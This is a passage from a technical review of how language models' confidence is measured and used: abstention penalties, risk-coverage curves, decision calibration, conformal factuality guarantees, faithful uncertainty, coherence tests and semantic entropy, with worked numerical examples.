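| Model | Penalty 0, no rubric | Penalty 1, no rubric | Penalty 0, open rubric | Penalty 1, open rubric |
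|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. For GPT-5, the check cut errors from 44% of questions to 14% but lowered accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

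When the rubric was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9. The gain at penalty 0 deserves less weight because the procedure was different. The models were told never to abstain, so the check was used instead to pick the better of the two answers.

Without the check, all four models had negative average scores at penalties 3 and 9, worse than the 0 that a program would have scored by replying "I don't know" to everything. A negative score means that a model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it chose to answer at penalty 3, and fewer than nine tenths at penalty 9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too little to bring their average scores up to zero.

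SimpleQA is an unusually harsh test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of its questions were included only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinated when answering them, so those models would probably score better on ordinary questions. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and don't present the results as a controlled comparison between models. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a method can improve scores on a benchmark with stated penalties even though it lowers accuracy.

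Training a model on such penalties is harder than testing it on them. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, with penalties that varied by question. They tested it at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the training had not included. None of their changes to the training gave a consistent gain. A separate scorer trained to judge the original model's answers worked better. On a set of trivia questions, using the scorer instead of the model's own recalibrated confidence raised the share answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set, which the scorer had not been trained on, it still scored below always abstaining. Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, so a larger effort might succeed.

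### Selective answering

A fixed penalty gives one score per model. To see how a model would do under many penalties, researchers sort its answers by confidence and measure how it does when it gives only the most confident ones. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk, the average loss on those it answers, which here is the error rate.

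Here are ten answers in order of confidence. Six are correct.

| Questions answered | Confidence of the last one | Grade of the last one | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Wrong | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Correct | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.60 | Correct | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.45 | Wrong | 2 | 0.29 |
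| 8 | 0.40 | Correct | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.25 | Wrong | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 | Wrong | 4 | 0.40 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. Its average height, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is 0.19 here. It would be 0.11 if the four errors had the lowest confidence, and about 0.40 if confidence ranked the answers randomly. Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on how many answers are correct.

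Someone who loses 1 for each error does best with the first six answers, which earn $5 - 1 = 4$. Someone who loses 3 does best with the first three, which earn 3. Both can tell where to stop from the confidence figures alone, because exactly six answers are above 0.5 and three are above 0.75.

### Whether calibration is necessary

Halving every confidence figure in the table lowers the average confidence from 0.6 to 0.3 while accuracy stays at 0.6, so the model becomes badly underconfident. But the answers stay in the same order, so every point on the curve is unchanged.

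Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective answering. The calibrated model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.6 showed that it isn't sufficient. They argue that developers who want selective answering should train for the curve directly.

Their method pools many attempts at many questions, usually 1,536 answers at a time, and ranks them by the confidence the model states. Each answer then earns or loses a number of points that depends on its rank. In a pool of ten, the most confident answer would be worth

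$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 2.93$$

and the least confident one $1/10$. A correct answer gains its points and a wrong one loses them. The weights come from the curve itself. An error at the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at every level of coverage, while one at the bottom raises it only when the model answers everything. Training then makes an answer more likely if it earned more than other attempts at the same question.

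Luo and colleagues compared this with two other kinds of training, one that rewards only correctness and one that also subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on either HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, or BigMath, a set of mathematics problems. These are the results on questions of the same kind as the training set, with lower figures better:

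| Training reward | AURC, HotPotQA | ECE, HotPotQA | AURC, BigMath | ECE, BigMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

On both datasets, training with the ranking reward gave the best risk-coverage curve, and training with the Brier reward gave the best calibration. On the 10% of HotPotQA questions where each model was most confident, accuracy was 66.0% with the ranking reward and 53.5% with the Brier reward. The ranking reward's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of questions, with an AURC of 0.41 against 0.46 after training on HotPotQA and 0.45 against 0.47 after training on BigMath.

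Better answers alone would improve the curve, so Luo and colleagues also looked at HotPotQA questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. With the ranking reward, average confidence was 0.89 on the questions they got right and 0.52 on those they got wrong. With the Brier reward, it was 0.45 and 0.39. This is good evidence that the ranking reward improved discrimination.

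A test on medical exam questions was less decisive. The models got between 57% and 59% right when they answered everything, and the goal was 75% accuracy on the answers they gave. Luo and colleagues used 1,272 questions to choose a confidence threshold for each model, then applied it to 1,273 new ones. The model with the ranking reward answered 3.0% of the new questions, with 78.9% accuracy. The model with the Brier reward answered 1.4%, with 72.2% accuracy, which missed the target. But it answered only 18 questions, and getting one more of them right would have raised its accuracy to 78%.

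The ranking reward also has its own penalty for errors. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct and its rank is worth $w$ points, it earns $w(2p - 1)$ on average. This is positive when $p$ is above one half, so training favours a high rank for any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The same threshold follows from a penalty of 1, which helps explain why the resulting confidence figures should not be read as probabilities.

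### What an order leaves out

The reply to Luo and colleagues is that users can't tell from the order of the answers alone how far down the list to trust them. When the confidences in the ten-question example are halved, the highest is 0.475. The user who loses 1 from an error has a threshold of 0.5, so if she takes the figures at face value, she ignores every answer and earns 0 instead of 4.

A user could find the right stopping point by testing. Suppose a hospital that loses 3 from an error grades a sample of answers and learns to stop at a halved confidence of 0.4. It gets the same three answers as before. If it then passes the system to a second user, who loses only 1, she can see from the order which answers to add next but not how many. To decide that, she needs to know how accurate the answers are at each level of confidence, and listing those accuracies recalibrates the model.

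Someone with one fixed cost of errors and enough graded answers to tune a threshold, as in the medical test, doesn't need calibration, but anyone who has to act on the confidence figures as given does. Calibration and ranking also conflict less than the training results suggest, because recalibration doesn't change the ranking. A developer could train for ranking first and correct the figures afterwards.

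### Calibration for a list of users

Full calibration serves users with every possible threshold. A developer who knows which users to expect can ask for less. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this weaker property decision calibration. It starts from a list of loss functions, one for each kind of user. Let $\delta$ be a decision rule that would be optimal for someone on the list if the predictions $\hat p$ were true. The predictions are decision-calibrated if, for every loss $\ell$ and every such rule,

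$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell\bigl(Y, \delta(\hat p)\bigr)$$

where $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and $Y$ is the real one. In words, the loss that the predictions lead each user to expect is the loss she gets on average.

So nobody on the list would do better with a rule meant for someone else on it. Each person's own rule has the lowest predicted loss for them, and for all these rules the predicted losses equal the real ones.

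For a chatbot whose users have thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the condition requires average confidence to match accuracy within each of the four bands that start at those values. Suppose the model gives 100 answers at 0.55, of which 65 are correct, and 100 at 0.7, of which 60 are correct. Both groups are miscalibrated by 0.1, but their combined average confidence and accuracy are both 0.625, so the condition holds. The users at 0 and 0.5 rightly use all 200 answers, and the other two rightly use none. But a new user with a threshold of 0.62 would wrongly use the answers that are right 60% of the time and ignore those that are right 65% of the time.

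The guarantee therefore depends on the list being complete and on new questions resembling the graded ones. Zhao and colleagues designed their method for predictions over many classes, such as types of skin lesion, where the number of examples needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Their method needs only polynomially many if users choose among a limited number of actions. When the only question is whether an answer is right, full calibration needs far fewer examples, so there is less to gain from their method.

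### Scores that average over costs

A developer who doesn't know the users' costs can average over them. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) defines a family of scores this way, one for each value of a parameter $n$. An error costs a user 1, a correct answer costs 0, and rejecting an answer costs $1-t$, where $t$ is her threshold. The score is the average cost over users with different thresholds, assuming that each user uses an answer exactly when its stated confidence $c$ is above her $t$.

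With $n = 1$, all thresholds count equally. If the answer is correct, users with thresholds above $c$ reject it and pay

$$\int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)^2$$

If the answer is wrong, the users above $c$ lose the same amount, and the users below $c$ lose a further $c$ in total. Estienne and colleagues double these amounts so that the loss at zero confidence is 1. The loss is then $(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $1 + c^2$ for a wrong one. Averaged over all answers, this is the error rate plus the Brier score.

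The equivalence connects the cost view to the case for calibration. A developer who averages open rubrics over every threshold from 0 to 1 rewards correct answers and penalises the Brier score, and so rewards confidence that is both calibrated and informative. The Brier reward that Luo and colleagues used as a comparison is 1 minus the Brier score.

When $n = 0$, the score gives more weight to cautious users. The penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 is 4.62, compared with 1.98 when $n = 1$. As $n$ grows, the score approaches the plain error rate.

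Estienne and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining confidence on 455 trivia questions, which they graded by hand because automatic grades were often wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, confidence stated in words and confidence computed from the probability of the answer's text had almost the same AURC, 0.024 and 0.025. But their $n = 0$ scores were 0.462 and 0.272, so the stated confidence was much worse for a cautious user who takes it at face value. Estienne and colleagues say their scores may not be appropriate for a user who plans to set her threshold by testing, and AURC would serve her better.

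### Guarantees on the error rate

Conformal methods are designed to limit errors without needing calibrated confidence. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies them to replies that contain many claims. Its method splits a reply into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a threshold. The remaining text is shorter and vaguer but more likely to be entirely true.

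The developer sets the threshold using a sample of replies that human annotators have checked for false claims. Suppose she has 99 checked replies and wants 90% of final replies to contain no false claim. For each checked reply, she finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then uses the 90th smallest of these 99 values. A new reply also has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the reply comes from the same source as the others, this value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen threshold removes every false claim from the new reply.

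The proof holds even when the confidence scores are poor. Poor scores only make the program delete more true claims. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the program could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness and still keep most of the original output.

The guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the checked ones, so it can fail when users turn to a different subject. It also counts a reply with every claim deleted as correct. If 80 replies out of 100 are empty and 10 of the other 20 contain an error, the 90% guarantee holds, although half of the replies with any content are partly false. Terven and colleagues point out the same gap in conformal methods for abstention, which limit the chance that a question gets a wrong answer, rather than the chance that a given answer is wrong. Other conformal methods offer different guarantees. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned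 Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that produces a set of replies that probably includes at least one acceptable reply, which the user then has to find.

### When the cost is unknown or disputed

Every method in this section requires someone to choose a penalty, a list of users, a weighting or an error limit, and nobody has done so for most questions people ask chatbots. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any penalty above zero, so it doesn't determine whether a model with a confidence of 0.6 should answer. The model should answer if the penalty is 1 but abstain if it is 2.

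A single penalty per question may also be too crude. In an example from the same paper, a sign that overstates how much a lift can carry is worse than a small mistake that misleads a student. A sign that understated the lift's capacity would be a milder error, even though it answers the same question.

People can also disagree about how confident a model should be before it answers, even when they all understand the harm an error would cause. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour's criminal record may be content with an answer that is probably right. The neighbour would bear most of the harm from a wrong answer and would set a much higher threshold. Better measurement won't settle whose threshold the developer should use.

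None of this justifies going back to accuracy, which sets the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Declining to answer whenever confidence is below 0.6 also implies a penalty of 1.5, whether or not the model's developer chose that figure deliberately, and an open rubric at least makes the choice visible.

Averaging over thresholds avoids picking one penalty, but the result still depends on how the thresholds are weighted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Estienne and colleagues found that confidence stated in words scored slightly better than text probability when all thresholds counted equally (0.113 against 0.121, where lower is better). When cautious users counted for more, it scored far worse (0.503 against 0.213). The average also assumes that users see a confidence figure and can act on it. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" has applied one threshold to everybody. To leave the decision to the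 user, it has to give the doubtful answer and make the doubt clear.

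## The view that words should match the model's own uncertainty

A chatbot can word a doubtful answer as "It was 1993" or as "I think it was 1993, but I could be wrong". Yona and colleagues want the choice to depend on how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. A model that meets this goal can still be wrong, but its wording shows whether its answer is likely to change.

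### Measuring doubt in answers and in words

An evaluator first asks the model the same question $k$ times. If $A$ is a claim in the model's reply and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ are the repeated answers, the model's confidence in $A$ is

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

Suppose the reply gives the year 1993. Of ten repeated answers, six are "1993" or "the early nineties" and four are other years. The confidence is 0.6, the share of answers that don't contradict the reply. Counting contradictions also helps when a question has several right answers. If the model is asked to name a Beatle, "Ringo Starr" and "Paul McCartney" are different answers, but they don't contradict each other, so the variation needn't lower the confidence.

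The doubt in the words is measured by decisiveness, the probability a reader would give to the claim from the wording of the reply alone. In practice a second language model estimates it. If a reply makes $n$ claims, its faithfulness is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl|\,\text{dec}(A_j) - \text{conf}(A_j)\,\bigr|$$

If "It was 1993" has a decisiveness of 0.95, its faithfulness is 0.65. "Possibly 1993", with a decisiveness of 0.55, would have a faithfulness of 0.95. An evaluator can run this test on a single answer, whereas calibration can only be measured over many. The evaluator also doesn't need to know the right answer, which is useful for obscure facts that nobody has graded.

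To compare models, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness over bands of confidence, weighting each band equally. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A score of 0.5 is meant to indicate that decisiveness is unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence averages one half. But a model that made every answer sound 50% likely would have an average gap of one quarter. It would score 0.75, higher than current models, although readers could not tell from its wording which answers it was more confident in. The score therefore has a weakness similar to ECE's, and a good result means little unless the wording also varies with confidence.

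### Why the goal may be easier to reach

Yona and colleagues doubt that models can separate their correct answers from their errors well enough to avoid errors without losing many correct answers, and their simulation of discarded answers illustrates the problem. Faithful uncertainty only requires a model to detect its own confidence, say 0.6, and choose words that match it, whether or not 60% of such answers are true. That confidence is inside the model even if no signal of truth is. The same confidence signal could help the model decide when to search for an answer.

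A program could meet the goal by asking the model the same question ten times, counting the contradictions and adding a hedge, but it would have to generate ten answers for every one it delivers. Matching the words to the uncertainty in a single reply is harder, because the model has to predict how its other replies would have turned out.

Training examples can also go out of date. If developers train a model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it has since learned, they teach it to express uncertainty it no longer has. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. They also warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of its own confidence.

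The uncertainty that a model's words should match depends on how the evaluator samples its answers. At a temperature of zero, the setting with the least randomness, the model normally gives the same answer every time, so its measured confidence is 1. Raising the temperature makes the same model's answers vary more, which lowers its measured confidence.

A model's answers can conflict for reasons other than a gap in knowledge. If someone asks "Who won the final?" without naming the tournament, a model may give several winners even though it can correctly name the winner of each tournament. The best reply would be "Which final do you mean?", because "I'm not sure" would misdescribe the problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests methods for estimating uncertainty on a dataset that labels the source of uncertainty. Many perform well when the only source is a gap in knowledge, but get worse or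 become misleading when there are other sources.

### Faithful or calibrated

Four hypothetical models show how faithful uncertainty and calibration can differ. Each model has the same figures for all its answers, and the ECE measures the calibration of the confidence its words convey.

| Model | Agreement among repeated answers | Confidence conveyed | Correct | Faithfulness | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
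| Faithful and calibrated | 0.7 | 0.7 | 70% | 1 | 0 |
| Faithful but consistently wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Calibrated but unfaithful | 0.95 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The second model might have learned a popular misconception. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. They also say that users can act on faithful wording whether or not the model is right. But a user who gains 1 from each correct answer and loses 3 from each error would lose 300 by acting on a hundred of these wrong answers.

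The third model might repeat what reference works say about a subject on which 30% of their entries are out of date. Because its answers hardly vary, faithful uncertainty would require it to sound 95% sure. The same user would then use all of its answers and lose $90 - 70 = 20$ on every hundred. But its developer has graded a sample of the answers and taught it to say "probably". With this calibrated wording, she ignores the answers and loses nothing. So better wording can reduce the harm from consistent errors even when the model learns no new facts.

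When a model is perfectly faithful, the confidence it conveys equals the rate at which its repeated answers agree, so its words are only as well calibrated as that rate. Faithful uncertainty is therefore most useful to readers when the rate is already calibrated. Yona and colleagues rely on such calibration when they argue for keeping doubtful answers, because they assume that 60% of the answers with 60% confidence are correct. They compare a faithful model to a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses, but patients trust a doctor's firm diagnoses because these are usually right.

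### Factuality and decisive answers

One objection is that work on hedging will take effort away from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues reply that developers already have strong incentives to add knowledge, and that a model with both more knowledge and better hedging is better than a model with only one of them. This is a reasonable reply about effort, but it leaves a problem with how developers report progress. Under their narrow definition of hallucination, a developer who rewords 40 confident errors as guesses can report 40 fewer hallucinations. Publishing the plain error rate as well would show that the number of errors hadn't changed.

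Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which may be partly why training on human ratings makes chatbots sound confident. Yona and colleagues reply that their goal doesn't cover creative work, and that in a long response a model can flag one date or one line of code without hedging the rest. That would make hedges less annoying, but people who ask factual questions may still rate a firm answer above a hedged one. A company that fears losing these users has a reason not to adopt the goal. Yona and colleagues offer no evidence about what users prefer, and they acknowledge that users' expectations would have to change.

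### Coherence among confidence figures

Tests of faithful uncertainty compare an answer with other answers to the same question. A broader test checks whether confidence figures across related questions are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

Suppose someone has confidence 0.9 in one answer and 0.8 in a rival answer that can't also be right. She should then consider 0.90 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the first answer is right, and 0.80 a fair price for the same ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost 1.70 and pay back at most 1, so she is certain to lose money if she buys both. Her incoherent confidences are also less accurate than they could be. If she lowered both by 0.35, her total squared error would fall from 0.65 to 0.405 if the first answer is right, from 0.85 to 0.605 if the second is, and from 1.45 to 0.505 if neither is.

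*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* turns this idea into a set of tests, which its conference abstract calls CoherenceBench. They cover three areas:

- **Structural coherence.** Confidence in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1. For a question with two steps, confidence should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second given the first. It should also be no higher than confidence in the second step alone once the first has been supplied.
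- **Faithfulness.** Confidence should stay the same when the question or the answer is reworded. (Yona and colleagues use the word differently.)
- **Usefulness.** Confidence should be calibrated and should separate correct answers from wrong ones.

The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and sampled 16 answers to each question. It compared the model's stated confidence, the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, and the share of sampled answers that agreed.

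Stated confidence was nearly always close to 1, even for rival answers to the same question. The total across those answers differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, roughly as if the model had given six different answers and called each of them certain. For the "True" probability, the average difference was 4.13. Agreement always passes this test because the shares of the answers always add up to 1.

The results were different for two-step questions. Stated confidence did well on the multiplication test, with an average deviation of 0.06, but only because the model stated confidence close to 1 for both steps and for the whole question. Agreement had an average deviation of 0.257. On 31% of questions, agreement was lower after the model was given the answer to the first step, which the paper treats as a violation of the rules of probability.

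That last conclusion is too strong. Suppose a model is asked where the director of a film was born. It is 90% confident that the director is Anna and certain that Anna was born in Lyon, so its confidence in "Lyon" is 0.9. It is then told that the director is Ben, about whom it has no information, and its confidence in any birthplace drops to 0.1. The model was wrong about the director, but it did not contradict itself. The multiplication test has the same flaw, because it uses the correct answer to the first step even when the model's own answer was different.

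Chance also contributes. If two questions both had a true agreement rate of 0.8 and each were sampled 16 times, a given one would show the higher rate about 41% of the time. The 31% is therefore an unreliable measure of incoherence. Five other models had rates between 14% and 40%, but their standard errors imply that each figure came from only about 14 to 40 questions.

The abstract's description of the estimators as "appearing well-calibrated" doesn't fit the main results either. Root-mean-square calibration error, a relative of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps, was 0.778 for stated confidence, 0.700 for the "True" probability and 0.251 for agreement. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, is a clearer example of calibration without coherence. Its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0, yet its totals differed from 1 by exactly 1 every time, as would happen if it stated zero confidence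 in every answer and got them all wrong.

The paper also suggests that calibration and coherence are independent, but in one of its experiments, telling an 8-billion-parameter model to think step by step improved both. The model's calibration error fell by 22% and its deviation on the multiplication test by 41%.

### Changes in wording and changes in meaning

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods of estimating confidence, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions. They wanted confidence to stay the same when only the wording of the instructions or the answer changed, and to change when the answer's meaning changed.

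In one simulation, a confidence method scores well on the usual measures even though it ignores the answer it is rating. Each simulated question has its own difficulty, which fixes the chance that any answer to it is correct. The method reports exactly that chance and gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. But if a model answers "Paris" on one attempt at a question and "Lyon" on the next, the method gives both answers the same confidence.

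Many of the real methods behaved much like this one. On SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, a set of general factual questions, they scored 0.89 to 1 for steadiness under rewording, where 1 means no change, and 0 to 0.25 for sensitivity to meaning. Stated confidence scored 0.03 and 0.07 for sensitivity, so it barely changed when a model switched from its most common answer to its rarest.

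Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate. A model that splits its probability evenly between two dates should have confidence 0.5 in each. However, Xia and colleagues compare the most common answer with the least common one, and a model's confidence in those two should usually differ.

They leave out agreement among repeated answers, the measure that faithful uncertainty depends on, because their scores already compare repeated answers. Agreement normally distinguishes a common answer from a rare one, but it is less steady under rewording. In the CoherenceBench experiment, paraphrasing a question changed agreement by 0.163 on average. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions around the question, which is an easier test. If a model's answers agree 80% of the time under one phrasing and 64% under another, it isn't clear which figure its words should match.

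### Why coherent beliefs can be false

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers train models for consistency directly. Standard training scores each answer separately. It can therefore miss a model that agrees with two users who hold opposite opinions, since each reply may look fine by itself. Pres and colleagues would add a term for pairs or larger groups of related answers, for example by maximising

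$$\text{ordinary objective} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is 0 if the answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the questions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

Another language model can often judge consistency without knowing the right answers. Pres and colleagues include calibration in their framework but note that it requires outside information, because someone has to grade the answers. Faithful uncertainty doesn't require that information, so it is easier to train for, but for the same reason it can't detect errors the model makes consistently.

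Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass a consistency test by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend keeping the ordinary objective. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, describe the same loophole in logical reasoning, where a model that endorses neither a statement nor its negation passes a test of consistency between them. Pres and colleagues also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

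A model can be confident and perfectly coherent but still wrong, because the laws of probability only restrict how its confidence figures relate to each other. A model could have confidence 0.95 that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.05 that Canberra is. It could also have confidence 0.95 that the capital is on the coast, and give the same figures however the questions are phrased. No set of bets at these figures would guarantee a loss, but someone who relied on them would pay $0.95 for a bet that returns $1 if Sydney is the capital, and would lose the money. Incoherence shows that at least one figure is wrong, so it is useful for detecting errors when the correct answers are unknown. Coherence is much weaker evidence that the figures are right.

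### What readers infer from the wording

Yona and colleagues define decisiveness by what a reader would believe, but they use a language model to estimate it. If people read the words differently than the model does, a reply can score perfectly on faithfulness and still mislead them. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) examines the difference between a model's confidence and people's impression of it. Yona and colleagues cite it on the danger of factual errors delivered in an authoritative tone.

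Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, each with an internal confidence of 0.7, and 70 are correct. It introduces each one with "I believe", which a reader takes to mean a 90% chance of being correct. A user who gains 1 from a correct answer and loses 3 from an error would use them all and lose 20 overall. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 for the model's internal confidence and 0.2 for the reader's impressions. A developer can measure the error in readers' impressions by showing people the replies, asking how likely each is to be correct, and comparing their estimates with the answers' grades.

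In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating or expressing a language model's uncertainty, all meant to help users make decisions. They found few human studies in the field. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the reviewed papers used, 15 were multiple-choice and only 6 were meaningfully connected to a task someone might ask a language model to help with. None involved decisions with serious consequences.

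Putting a calibrated number next to each answer would remove the ambiguity of phrases like "I believe", but it might not improve decisions. Devic and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice from an algorithm than with calibrated advice. This could happen if people give advice too little weight, because exaggerated confidence would offset that tendency. They also cite a proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that calibrated predictions are suboptimal when combined with a person's own.

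These results don't contradict the earlier argument that acting on calibrated confidence is the best policy, because that argument applies to someone who takes the figure at face value and has no other information. A doctor who has examined the patient knows things the model doesn't, and may also trust it too much or too little. Most of the human studies used older kinds of predictive model, which don't write explanations or sound like a person, so the studies are weak evidence about chatbots. They are also a poor reason to exaggerate confidence on purpose, since exaggeration that helps a reader who discounts advice would mislead one who doesn't.

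Devic and colleagues recommend comparing people who get no advice, advice alone, or advice with its uncertainty, on tasks that resemble real work. Such a study could show whether a lower ECE or a higher faithfulness score leads to better decisions. Software that reads the confidence figure directly can safely use it as stated if the figure is calibrated. When a person reads a sentence instead, her decision depends on the calibration of the estimate she forms from it.

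## Whether calibration can be defined and measured for free text

All four views require a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. For free text, both depend on first deciding which texts count as the same answer.

### One answer in several wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model would give one of these six replies:

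| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.25 |
| "Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.18 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| "Canberra is Australia's capital" | 0.12 |
| "That would be Canberra" | 0.10 |

"Sydney" is the most likely text, but three quarters of the replies name Canberra. No wording of the right answer has a probability above 0.2, yet together the five have 0.75. To add them up, an evaluator needs a rule $B$ that puts every reply $y$ to a question $x$ into a group. The probability of group $k$ is then

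$$\pi_k = \sum_{y:\,B(x,y)=k} p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible reply to a real question, so evaluators sample replies and use the share that falls in each group.

Semantic entropy is the best-known measure built on such groups. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, credit it to work by Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and to a 2024 article in *Nature* by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who used it to detect hallucinations. Farquhar's group put two replies together if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is

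$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every reply means the same thing and grows as the replies spread over more meanings. In the example it is 0.56, while the entropy of the six separate texts is 1.75, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

Semantic entropy can rank answers from more to less doubtful, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy. Two questions can also have different entropies even when the largest group of answers has the same share. If that share is 0.6 and one other group has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If the remaining 0.4 is split evenly among four groups, the entropy is 1.23. Tests of calibration therefore use the share of the largest group.

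Grouping may not be necessary for ranking alone. Aichberger and colleagues tried a measure that takes much less computation, the probability of the text a model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. Its AUROC averaged 0.72 over 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy computed from group shares. On full-sentence answers, each measure did better on three of the six models.

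### Comparing a group's share with correctness

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested calibration by sampling 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. For factual questions, a second language model reduced full-sentence replies to short answers and decided which answers matched. The researchers took the most common answer as the tested model's answer, and the share of replies that gave it as the model's confidence. They then checked whether that answer matched the reference answer.

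This procedure grades the majority answer, but a chatbot user normally sees only one reply. If the largest group has a share of 0.6, the user gets a different answer 40% of the time, and the 0.6 does not measure confidence in that answer.

The definition of calibration also includes the rule for grouping replies. Suppose 90% of a model's replies date an event to 1939, and 50% of all its replies say "September 1939". "September 1939" implies "1939" but not the reverse, so a rule that groups replies only when each implies the other keeps them apart. The model's confidence is then 0.5, whereas a rule that groups replies by year alone gives 0.9. Neither rule is wrong, but Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to a chosen rule, and a model can be calibrated under one rule and not another.

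### Why training on tokens can calibrate meanings

Next-token training doesn't use meanings, so it isn't obvious why the shares of these groups should ever match accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why they can by extending the argument that a proper score rewards relabelling.

Suppose that on questions where a model's largest group has a share of 0.75, that group's answer is right only 60% of the time. Halving the probability of every text in the group, then rescaling the probabilities to add to 1, changes the share to 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. It also lowers the average logarithmic loss by about 0.05 per question, so training should favour the change.

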